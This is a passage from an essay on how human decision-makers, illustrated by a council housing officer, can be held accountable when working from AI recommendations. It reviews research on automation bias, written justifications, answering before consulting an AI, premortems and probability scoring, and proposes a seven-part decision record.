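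In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that people who must account for something they cannot undo put most of their effort into working out why they are right and their critics are wrong. He thinks this makes them "more extreme and more rigid".

The housing officer could easily react in either unhelpful way. If she has to write her reasons only after signing, she will probably defend the refusal. If she knows that her manager dislikes acceptances, she knows which reasons will please him. Even with a neutral manager, she may take the AI's recommendation as a sign of what the council wants, since the council bought the system. A council that wants her to think should therefore ask for her reasons before she decides and make clear that it has no preferred answer.

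Having to give written reasons can improve accuracy but also encourage conformity. In *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students rated other people's work performance in a simulation. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate, but they also gave higher ratings if the researchers had told them that earlier ratings were too low. Similarly, *Do the Right Thing* reports that accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

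### Judging the process or the result

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they decide or for how their decisions turn out (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*). Under pure process accountability, the officer would have to show that she had examined the medical evidence properly, and nobody would blame her if the man later came to harm that she could not have foreseen. Under pure outcome accountability, the organisation would judge her only by what happened to him.

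In laboratory experiments, people usually make better decisions when they must justify how they decided (process accountability) than when they are judged on results (outcome accountability). Process accountability has led people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and give up sooner on failing projects. One explanation is that people judged on results become anxious and get no guidance on how to achieve good ones.

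Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to real organisations. Participants in the experiments usually did not know which methods the evaluators approved of, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually do know, and can follow the approved procedure even when it is a bad one. The experiments also often promised the process group an interview about their thinking, while some offered the outcome group only a bonus. The process group may have done better partly because they felt somebody valued their opinion.

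*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment, which randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the rest. Those accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for following good forecasting practice, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for good practice shared knowledge in a way that helped other people more. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for good practice, and better at sharing knowledge than those accountable only for accuracy.

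Unlike forecasters, the housing officer seldom finds out whether she was right, since no later event settles whether the man was "vulnerable" on the day she refused him. Successful reviews are some evidence of bad refusals, but they cover only applicants who ask for a review, and nobody who was wrongly accepted will ask for one. The council could have senior officers decide a random sample of her cases again without seeing her answers. Otherwise it can only judge her process, so it is important that her written reasons reflect what she did.

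Having to explain how a judgement was made may also have no effect on its accuracy. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports two experiments in which people had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. The researchers thought this might help on tasks where people had to weigh separate pieces of information, and hurt on tasks where they did better by remembering similar cases. Having to justify their judgements changed neither people's accuracy nor their strategy, but it lowered their confidence.

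### Accountability and automated aids

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish omission errors, in which people miss a problem that an automated aid did not mention, from commission errors, in which they follow its wrong instructions. Skitka's *Automation* measured both with 80 students in a simulated flying task. Half had a monitoring aid that told them when to respond to events on their instruments. The aid failed to mention six of 100 events, and students with it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the researchers had told them that the other instruments were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

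In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So it seems to matter what people have to answer for. A council that questions its officers mainly about how quickly they close cases has little reason to expect them to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

The evidence from professional pilots is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If so, an employer could not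 make careless pilots more careful by telling them they will be held accountable.

Accountability may help most when a decision aid is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who searched for targets using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but not if they were held accountable.

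### Writing a reason for each AI suggestion

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on written reasons and modern AI. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for testing a claim about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal.

The researchers had instructed the AI to give four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. One flawed suggestion contained an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references. Another recommended irrelevant data, a third misinterpreted the possible results, and the last offered a structure that did not suit a proposal. A note warned every student that AI can make mistakes.

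For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also write a brief reason each time. Students who only chose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who gave reasons accepted 41%. Students who only chose accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and those who gave reasons accepted 86%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The table converts these percentages into suggestions per student.

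| Average per student | Chose only | Chose and gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted, out of 4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted, out of 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

A student who accepted every suggestion would have made four correct decisions, and students who chose without giving reasons did little better. Giving reasons led students to accept one fewer flawed suggestion on average, but they still accepted 1.6.

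A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions at once, as many commercial writing tools allow, and 32% of them did. Among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight, so requiring more clicks seems to have made very little difference. Among students who gave reasons, 16% accepted all eight, though the difference between them and the students who clicked without giving reasons narrowly missed statistical significance.

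Students took longer when they gave reasons. Among those who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. Among those who accepted every suggestion, the median was 123 seconds with reasons and 53 without.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose giving reasons always takes 22 seconds longer and cuts acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. If half the suggestions are flawed, as in this experiment, people spend about three extra minutes for each flawed suggestion they avoid accepting. If only one in twenty is flawed, they spend about half an hour. That is far too long to spend avoiding a clumsy sentence in an essay, but reasonable for avoiding a mistake that makes a man lose his home. People might also behave differently if they rarely saw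 a bad suggestion.

### What the students wrote

Many of the reasons were poor. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others relied on a general rule, such as "more evidence is always good", without considering the quality of the evidence in question. Some repeated the AI's description of the benefits, especially for the unsuitable structure, which students said would improve the flow or readability of their proposal.

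Students also rejected bad suggestions for bad reasons. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented or misapplied theory mentioned anything factually wrong with it. Another reason, given by 24, was that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. One asked why they would propose evidence against their own side. That student made the right decision, but would presumably also have rejected a real theory that contradicted the proposal.

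This matters for ownership because the experiment counted a lucky rejection as a success. A housing officer who rejected the AI's recommendation because she disliked its tone might reach the right result, but she could not defend her decision. The students' reasons at least let the researchers distinguish lucky rejections from well-reasoned ones, which they could not have done from the choices alone.

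Tao and colleagues suspect that students who already knew the subject were better able to spot the flaws, and that requiring reasons may therefore help those students most. The researchers could not test this because the activity was anonymous. If they are right, a new housing officer would benefit less than an experienced one, although she probably needs the help more.

### Was it the writing or the extra time?

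Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to having to put reasoning into words. Their design cannot establish this, as they acknowledge. Students who had to write also spent longer on the task, and being asked for a reason may have hinted that some suggestions were bad.

The researchers argue that a hint alone would have made students reject more suggestions of every kind, which did not happen. This is a fair argument that suspicion alone does not explain the result, but it does not rule out the effect of extra time. Students who read each suggestion twice might also get better at telling good ones from bad ones without writing anything. They propose a further experiment in which some students write something equally long that does not evaluate the suggestions.

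Students who gave reasons and accepted everything took about as long as students who gave no reasons and were selective. This suggests that time spent on the page did not guarantee careful thought. However, some of that time went on typing, and the students' own choices determined which group they fell into.

What a council should require depends on whether the students improved because they took more time or because they wrote down their reasons. If the extra time caused the improvement, a compulsory pause might work as well as a written reason and be much less annoying. If the writing caused it, officers need to write reasons even when they feel sure. In either case, a council that demands reasons without allowing time for them should not expect the same improvement.

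### Answering first, waiting or having to ask

Requiring reasons is one example of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes a person think before accepting a recommendation. An influential 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared three other versions, in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that these steps reduced overreliance more than simply showing people the AI's explanation, but people liked them less. Staff who find a step irritating will look for ways around it, and managers may drop it.

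Spillner and colleagues call the wider evidence on answering first unclear. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, answering first improved the combined performance of people and AI. In a later study by Fogliato and colleagues, it made people less likely to agree with the AI, which improves decisions only if they disagree when the AI is wrong.

Spillner and colleagues analysed answers from 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 65.5% for first answers to 72.3% for final answers. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so people with AI help did about as well as if they had copied its suggestions.

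People often paid little attention to the AI's explanation. They spent less than five seconds on the second step in 45% of cases. To test whether people were reading, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. However, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on.

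People generally took nearly twice as long over their final answer when the AI disagreed with them. This is probably the main advantage of answering first, because a disagreement shows the officer where to look again, although it cannot reveal mistakes that the officer and the AI share. The analysis covered only people who answered first, so it cannot show whether they did better than people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also answered first, but still changed some right answers to the AI's wrong ones.

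Slower decisions were not more accurate either. People who spent more than 20 seconds on their final answer were right 67% of the time, compared with 75% for those who spent less than two seconds. People may have spent longer on harder cases, so this does not show that slowing down is harmful. It is still a reason not to use time spent as a measure of a decision's quality.

Attempts to improve how people rely on AI have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good AI advice and rejected bad advice. The interventions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Because there were many kinds of intervention, these counts don't show whether cognitive forcing in particular works. Nearly all the studies used novices, and an experienced housing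 officer may need different help.

### When reasons become a form to fill in

Some of the students in *Think Before You Accept* gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion. They happened to be right, but an officer with twelve cases waiting could just as easily write "supported by the medical evidence" on every refusal.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss the same danger among intelligence analysts. Critics of process accountability fear that it can turn into a ritual that protects an agency from awkward questions, while analysts spend their energy convincing superiors of their rigour instead of understanding the world. Analysts judged on results, however, can make themselves look accurate by choosing easy things to predict. Tetlock and Mellers describe ways to combine the two kinds of accountability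 so that each can partly correct the other's failures.

More specific questions may help. Tao and colleagues propose asking people which aspects of a suggestion they should check, by what criteria, and what evidence they need before accepting it. Such questions would be harder to answer with "it's reasonable", though the experiment did not test them.

Even good questions about the AI's suggestions would not be enough in the housing case. The students judged eight suggestions that they could see, so they could make only commission errors. The officer could conscientiously justify every sentence on the page without ever opening the psychiatrist's report, so the council would also have to ask about what the page left out.

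She could also have the AI write her reasons. It could answer a specific question about the psychiatrist as easily as a vague one, and she would skip both the extra 22 seconds and any thinking they had prompted. Tao and colleagues did not report whether any of their students had AI write their reasons, but 59 of the 129 said they had used AI while drafting their proposals, mostly to improve the writing. Some university teachers in Australia now ask students to keep a log with 50 to 75 words of justification for each AI output they accept or reject, but an AI can write such a log in seconds.

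A ban would be hard to enforce, and some officers have good reasons to want help with their writing. The council could instead tell officers in advance that a colleague will discuss a few randomly chosen cases with them before the decisions go out. In the 1989 experiment, the people who thought most carefully were expecting a conversation with someone whose views they did not know. An officer who expects such a conversation has an incentive to understand the reasons for her decision, even if an AI wrote them down. She can also still change her mind, because she has not yet refused anybody.

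## How to record alternatives and uncertainties

An officer who has to discuss a case with a colleague before the decision goes out needs more than her memory to work from. A decision record gives her that, and gives the applicant's adviser something to question later. The version described here has seven parts:

1. the question, and her first view of it before she consults the AI;
2. the evidence she read herself;
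3. what the AI contributed;
4. the best alternative, and why she rejected it;
5. the main uncertainties, with a probability where one is meaningful;
6. what would change the decision; and
7. her final reasons, written without the AI's text in view.

She writes them in this order because a note of what she thought before seeing the AI's page is of little use if she writes it afterwards. Experiments support some parts better than others, and a few are based only on common sense.

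### The question and the first view

It makes sense to write down the legal question, because an officer who has it in front of her is more likely to notice that the AI's page mostly answers an easier one. The legal test compares the man, if homeless, with an ordinary person, but the page is mostly about whether his condition is stable now.

The first view guards against a page that influences how she reads everything after it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *First Impressions*, with 278 people who rated four products sold on Amazon. Everyone saw a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers' estimates imply that an unfavourable summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points if people saw it before the reviews, but by only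 0.6 if they saw it afterwards. A favourable summary raised ratings by about 0.3 points if seen first and 0.15 if seen afterwards. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes changed their product ratings more.

Answering before consulting an AI does not reliably lead to better decisions, however. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 American doctors, those who answered before consulting a version of GPT-4 scored 82%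 on diagnostic cases, while those who could use it from the start scored 85%. That difference could easily be chance, but the second group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

A stronger reason to record a first view is that nobody can measure the AI's influence on a decision without one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts given AI advice made estimates that were, on average, about halfway between their own independent estimate and the AI's, and that the AI influenced them more under time pressure. A council that kept its officers' first views could look for the same pattern.

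The officer should also note how sure she is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study of 27 people who gave their own answers before seeing an AI's. When the two differed, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% if they had been most confident. A colleague checking her records might therefore start with the cases where she abandoned a firm view.

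She should keep her first view out of the prompt. In one arm of Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors gave GPT-4 their initial answers along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. GPT-4 is an old model, but the precaution takes no extra effort.

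### The evidence she read and what the AI contributed

A list of what the officer read herself addresses the worst failure in the original housing case, which was that nobody opened the psychiatrist's report. Wang and colleagues' experiment also supports reading the documents. Reviews influenced people about as much when read after a summary as before it. When the reviews and summary conflicted, people changed their rating about three-quarters of the time after reading the reviews, but only about half the time after reading the summary. However, the participants read four short reviews, which are much easier to absorb than a sixty-page file, so an officer may find it harder to disregard a misleading summary.

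The list should include what she did not read. It should also give the age of important documents. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to do this when age affects the quality of a source.

Noting what the AI contributed helps because people later mistake its ideas for their own. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment also overestimated how well they had remembered where ideas came from, so an officer who has forgotten an idea's source may not feel unsure about it. HaLLMark, a writing tool that Zindulka and colleagues mention, can record some of this by keeping a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. That history wouldn't show the council which contributions the officer found persuasive, so she still has to write that down herself.

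### The best alternative

Writing out the best case for the other decision helps counter one-sided reasoning, and it has better experimental support than most other parts of the record. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A form with the question "What is the best case for the other decision?" should therefore work better than one where officers confirm that they considered the evidence fairly.

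Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found something similar with experts in a real-world setting. When the experts listed arguments against a figure the researchers had given them, the figure influenced their own estimates less. An AI's recommendation may influence an officer's judgement in a similar way, though it is not a figure.

A paragraph that states the alternative fairly and gives the reason for rejecting it should be enough, and she probably doesn't need an elaborate method. Some intelligence agencies teach analysts a formal procedure for comparing evidence with several competing explanations. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites experiments in which British analysts showed little of the bias this procedure is meant to correct, and may have reasoned with more sophistication than it prescribes.

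Another way to find the case against a decision is a "premortem", in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and list the reasons. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on premortems "thin". In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people produced about 30% more reasons for a future outcome if they imagined that it had certainly happened. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, but a 2007 article promoting premortems reported the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

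Later studies are more encouraging. Collins describes one in which 178 students assessed a flu lockdown plan. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In another, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams, and the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. *Premortem light* reports that teams using a short version made better plans and fewer errors without taking longer overall. People may also be able to do a premortem alone. In a small experiment with 43 students, *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no significant difference between individual and group premortems.

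The exercise can also produce excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) summarises four studies with 2,345 people, most of whom were predicting sports results or setting themselves health goals. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people blamed the failures they imagined on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were also no more likely than others to act to improve their results. The officer might do better to imagine that a senior colleague has overturned her decision and ask what she could have found out but didn't, though this wording is only a sensible guess at a remedy.

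### Uncertainties and probabilities

If an officer writes only "probably", she can later claim that she was nearly certain or that she had serious doubts. A number prevents this only if its meaning is clear. No later event will show whether the man was "vulnerable", so she could estimate the chance that a senior officer who decided the case again from the whole file would find that he has priority need. The council can check such estimates whenever it has senior officers decide a sample of cases again.

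The officer must not use the number as a measure of how vulnerable the man is, because that would be unlawful. If she cannot say what would make an estimate right or wrong, she should describe her doubt in words instead of giving a number.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such estimates. As *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains, it compares the probability given to each possible answer with 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, squares the differences and adds them up. If the officer estimates an 80% chance of priority need and the senior officer finds priority need, the first officer's score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The last column of the table shows her average score if the true chance is 80%.

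| Officer's estimate | Score if the senior officer finds priority need | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

She gets the best average by reporting what she really thinks. Hedging at 60% costs her exactly as much as claiming to be certain.

Scoring can reveal mistakes that nobody would see in a single case. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that the scientists leading trials gave them an average 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did. Training can also improve people's estimates. Over four years of forecasting tournaments, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6%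 to 11%. Housing officers would get slower and less certain feedback, however, because they would have to wait for a panel, which isn't needed to find out whether a trial closed on time.

### What would change the decision, and the final reasons

If the officer names in advance what would change her decision, she will find it harder to explain away bad news later. ICD 203 similarly tells analysts to identify, where appropriate, "indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments". The case for this is mostly common sense, and the closest experiment gives it little support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some people first answered a "what if" question about how the result would change if a key step were different. They were not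 significantly better at judging the AI's work than people who got no questions.

Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions seemed to help more in a simple comparison, but after statistical adjustment, people who answered them did worse than people who got no questions. However, these questions were all about an AI's plan, not the person's own decision. Even if naming an indicator does not improve the decision, the council will know when to look at the case again.

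The officer closes the AI's page and writes the final reasons from memory, then checks the facts against the file. This is meant to keep her from adopting wording she does not understand. If she cannot explain the decision without the page, she is not ready to sign. The evidence for this step is indirect. Studies of essay writers and programming students suggest that people remember less of work they did with AI, but the studies did not test whether restating the reasons helps.

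She must already have noted what the AI contributed, since rewriting an idea makes its source harder to remember.

### The officer's completed record

Suppose the housing officer had kept a record like this from the start. She interviews the man and reads three documents before opening the AI's page. The AI recommends refusal because his condition is stable on medication and his sister supports him.

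| Part | What the officer writes |
|---|---|
| Question and first view | Tuesday, 9.40, AI page not yet opened. If homeless, would he be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person? Probably yes, 60%. His psychiatrist expected a relapse without a home, but that was two years ago. |
| Evidence I read | Before the AI page: my interview notes, the psychiatrist's report, his sister's note. After it: the GP's letter, our medical adviser's opinion. I did not read the old prescription records. |
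| What the AI contributed | It recommended refusal and cited the GP for "stable on medication". This sent me to the GP's letter. The GP actually wrote that he has been stable since he moved into a temporary room, and that he stopped taking his tablets for three weeks in March while he was sleeping on friends' sofas. |
| Best alternative | Refuse. Our adviser thinks the condition is manageable, and his sister visits most Sundays. I reject this because the adviser has never met him and does not mention March, and a weekly visit will not keep him on daily medication. |
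| Main uncertainty | Did he stop because he had nowhere settled to live, or for some other reason? 80% that a senior officer would find priority need. |
| What would change this | The GP telling us that he stopped for another reason, or proof that somebody will see him every day. |
| Final reasons, page closed | When he last had nowhere settled to live, he stopped his treatment. His psychiatrist had predicted a relapse in those conditions, and nobody sees him often enough to prevent it. An ordinary person would not face that risk, and it would make him much less able to cope. He has priority need. |

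After the AI recommended refusal, her estimate rose because the GP's letter supported the opposite decision. The recommendation depended heavily on an incomplete account of that letter, so it gave her little reason to change her mind once she had read the letter. If she had known only that a fairly accurate system disagreed with her, she should have become less sure.

A colleague can also question the size of the change. Going from 60% to 80% raises the odds from 3:2 to 4:1. If the officer gives the recommendation no weight, she is treating a letter like this as nearly three times as likely in a case with priority need as in one without. The colleague might reply that people stop taking antidepressants for many reasons. The officer has already named this as her main uncertainty, and a phone call to the GP might resolve it.

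The AI deserves some credit as well. Its page understated the letter, but she opened the letter because the page cited it.

### A poor record of the same decision

The officer could have reached the same decision for the same reasons and written this instead:

"I carefully considered the AI summary and all the medical evidence. I checked the AI's output and used my own judgement throughout. I am satisfied with high confidence that the applicant is vulnerable."

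Every sentence might be true, more or less. But a reader could not use this note to answer any of these questions:

- What did she think before she saw the AI's page?
- Which documents did she open, and did she leave any out?
- What did the AI recommend, and did she follow it or override it?
- What was the best argument for refusing him?
- Is she confident that the evidence is good, or that her conclusion is right?
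- If his sister moves in with him next month, should the council think again?

If the officer changed "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable", the note would support a refusal equally well. A manager can test whether a record is useful by making the same change. With that change, the completed record would no longer make sense, because the events in March are a reason to accept him.

### What other fields record

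Intelligence analysts, students and researchers already keep some of these notes. The American intelligence standards date from 2007. Congress had required evaluations of how agencies analyse intelligence, in response to the September 11 attacks and a mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

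Student logs are newer. Another example, besides the Australian decision logs, comes from Tao and colleagues, who describe a writing course in which students recorded their prompts, the outputs they consulted, what they accepted or rejected, and why. The students' writing became more fluent, but the course also taught them a method for working with AI, so the improvement may not have come from the log.

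*Be transparent* recommends that researchers using AI for high-impact work "document explicitly which decisions were yours and which outputs were AI-generated". It also suggests a check for each kind of output. For example, researchers should recalculate a statistic from the raw data, and test an interpretation by generating it two or three times and arguing against it.

| Part of the record | Intelligence standards | Student logs | Research guidance |
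|---|---|---|---|
| First view before AI | No | No | No |
| Evidence | Sources, with their quality and age | AI outputs consulted | Checks against original sources |
| AI's contribution | Not specifically | Prompts and outputs | Outputs the AI generated |
| Alternatives | Plausible rival explanations | Only whether to accept each output | Arguments against an interpretation |
| Uncertainty | Standard terms tied to percentages | No | Whether repeated runs agree |
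| What would change the decision | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons | Facts, assumptions and judgements, kept apart | A reason for each choice | Which decisions were the researcher's |

A housing officer could borrow more from the intelligence standards than from the other sources, but they don't cover her main problem, because they were not written for analysts who start from an AI's draft. The student logs cover AI use, but not what the AI leaves out. The research guidance has a similar weakness, since an AI might produce the same lopsided summary three times in a row.

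The intelligence standard ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. The officer's 60% and her 80% could both be "likely", so a record that used only these words might hide the most important change in her thinking. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* discusses an experiment by Wintle and colleagues, who found that the scheme did not produce the shared understanding one would expect for such important messages. The experiment's scoring may have been too harsh, but an officer can avoid the problem by recording the percentage.

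Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, which is different from the probability that the judgement is right. An analyst could have excellent evidence that an event has an even chance of happening. ICD 203 therefore forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But National Intelligence University reports that the directive did not define confidence levels, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently.

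Long use does not prove that the standards for intelligence analysis work. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that influential insiders shaped the profession's norms without testing them properly, and that some of these norms may make analysis worse. Managers also struggle to judge whether analysts have met the standards. According to *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters applied them unreliably and that a dependable assessment took at least three raters. A council should therefore be wary of letting one manager grade the quality of its officers' records.

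### How much to write

Few decisions need all seven parts. ICD 203 tells analysts to apply its standards in a way that suits the work's purpose and the time available. How much an officer writes should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, how easily somebody could reverse it, and whether anyone is likely to ask for her reasons.

If the AI only put the medical letters in date order, one line is enough: "AI sorted the letters; I checked the dates." If it drafted a routine reply about which documents an applicant should bring, she might add what she changed and why.

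A decision that matters but is easy to correct, such as which of two support services to contact first, needs three or four sentences covering her first view, the AI's suggestion, the best alternative and the reason for her choice. A refusal that could leave a man homeless needs the full note, as does an override on a serious matter or any case in which the AI changed her mind.

These levels are a matter of good sense. Officers may treat too many cases as routine, especially when they agree with the AI, so the council should decide in advance which kinds of decision always need a full note.

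### What a record costs

The most obvious drawback is the time it takes. Recording a first view may add little. Fogliato and colleagues found that it did not lengthen the radiologists' work, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial who answered first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The rest of the record takes longer. If a full note takes fifteen minutes, notes for thirteen cases will take more than three hours, on top of the 26 hours it would take to read the files. If the employer does not allow time for both, officers will skip either the notes or the reading.

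An honest record can also help an opponent. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe holding premortems in government "without a written record", partly because a leak to the press or Congress could distort the issues and weaken support for the strategy. A council's lawyers might similarly worry about a note that gives a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If the officer had refused the man, his solicitor would quote the best argument she had recorded for accepting him.

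But a council has to explain its decisions anyway, and a note showing that the officer weighed the psychiatrist's report is much easier to defend than no note. A reasonable compromise is to let officers throw away rough thinking, such as a list of imagined failures, but require them to keep the dated first view, the AI's page and the final reasons. The council should set this rule before any dispute, because destroying notes after a complaint would look like concealment.

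An officer who writes 83% probably cannot explain why it is not 78%, so she should round to the nearest ten. The council should not draw strong conclusions from a few scores. If she gives 50 applicants an 80% chance and her estimates are sound, senior officers should find priority need in about 40 of those cases, but any number from 35 to 45 would be unsurprising.

The hardest problem to control is that officers may write to protect themselves. They might list every document whether or not it mattered, put 50% on everything, or blame any future mistake on unclear evidence, much as Gandhi's participants blamed bad luck. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to minimise the risk of being wrong, but that instruction won't achieve much if managers punish honest doubt. If they reprimand an officer who writes "I did not read the prescription records" but not a colleague who writes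 "all evidence considered", the council will soon have many records like the second.
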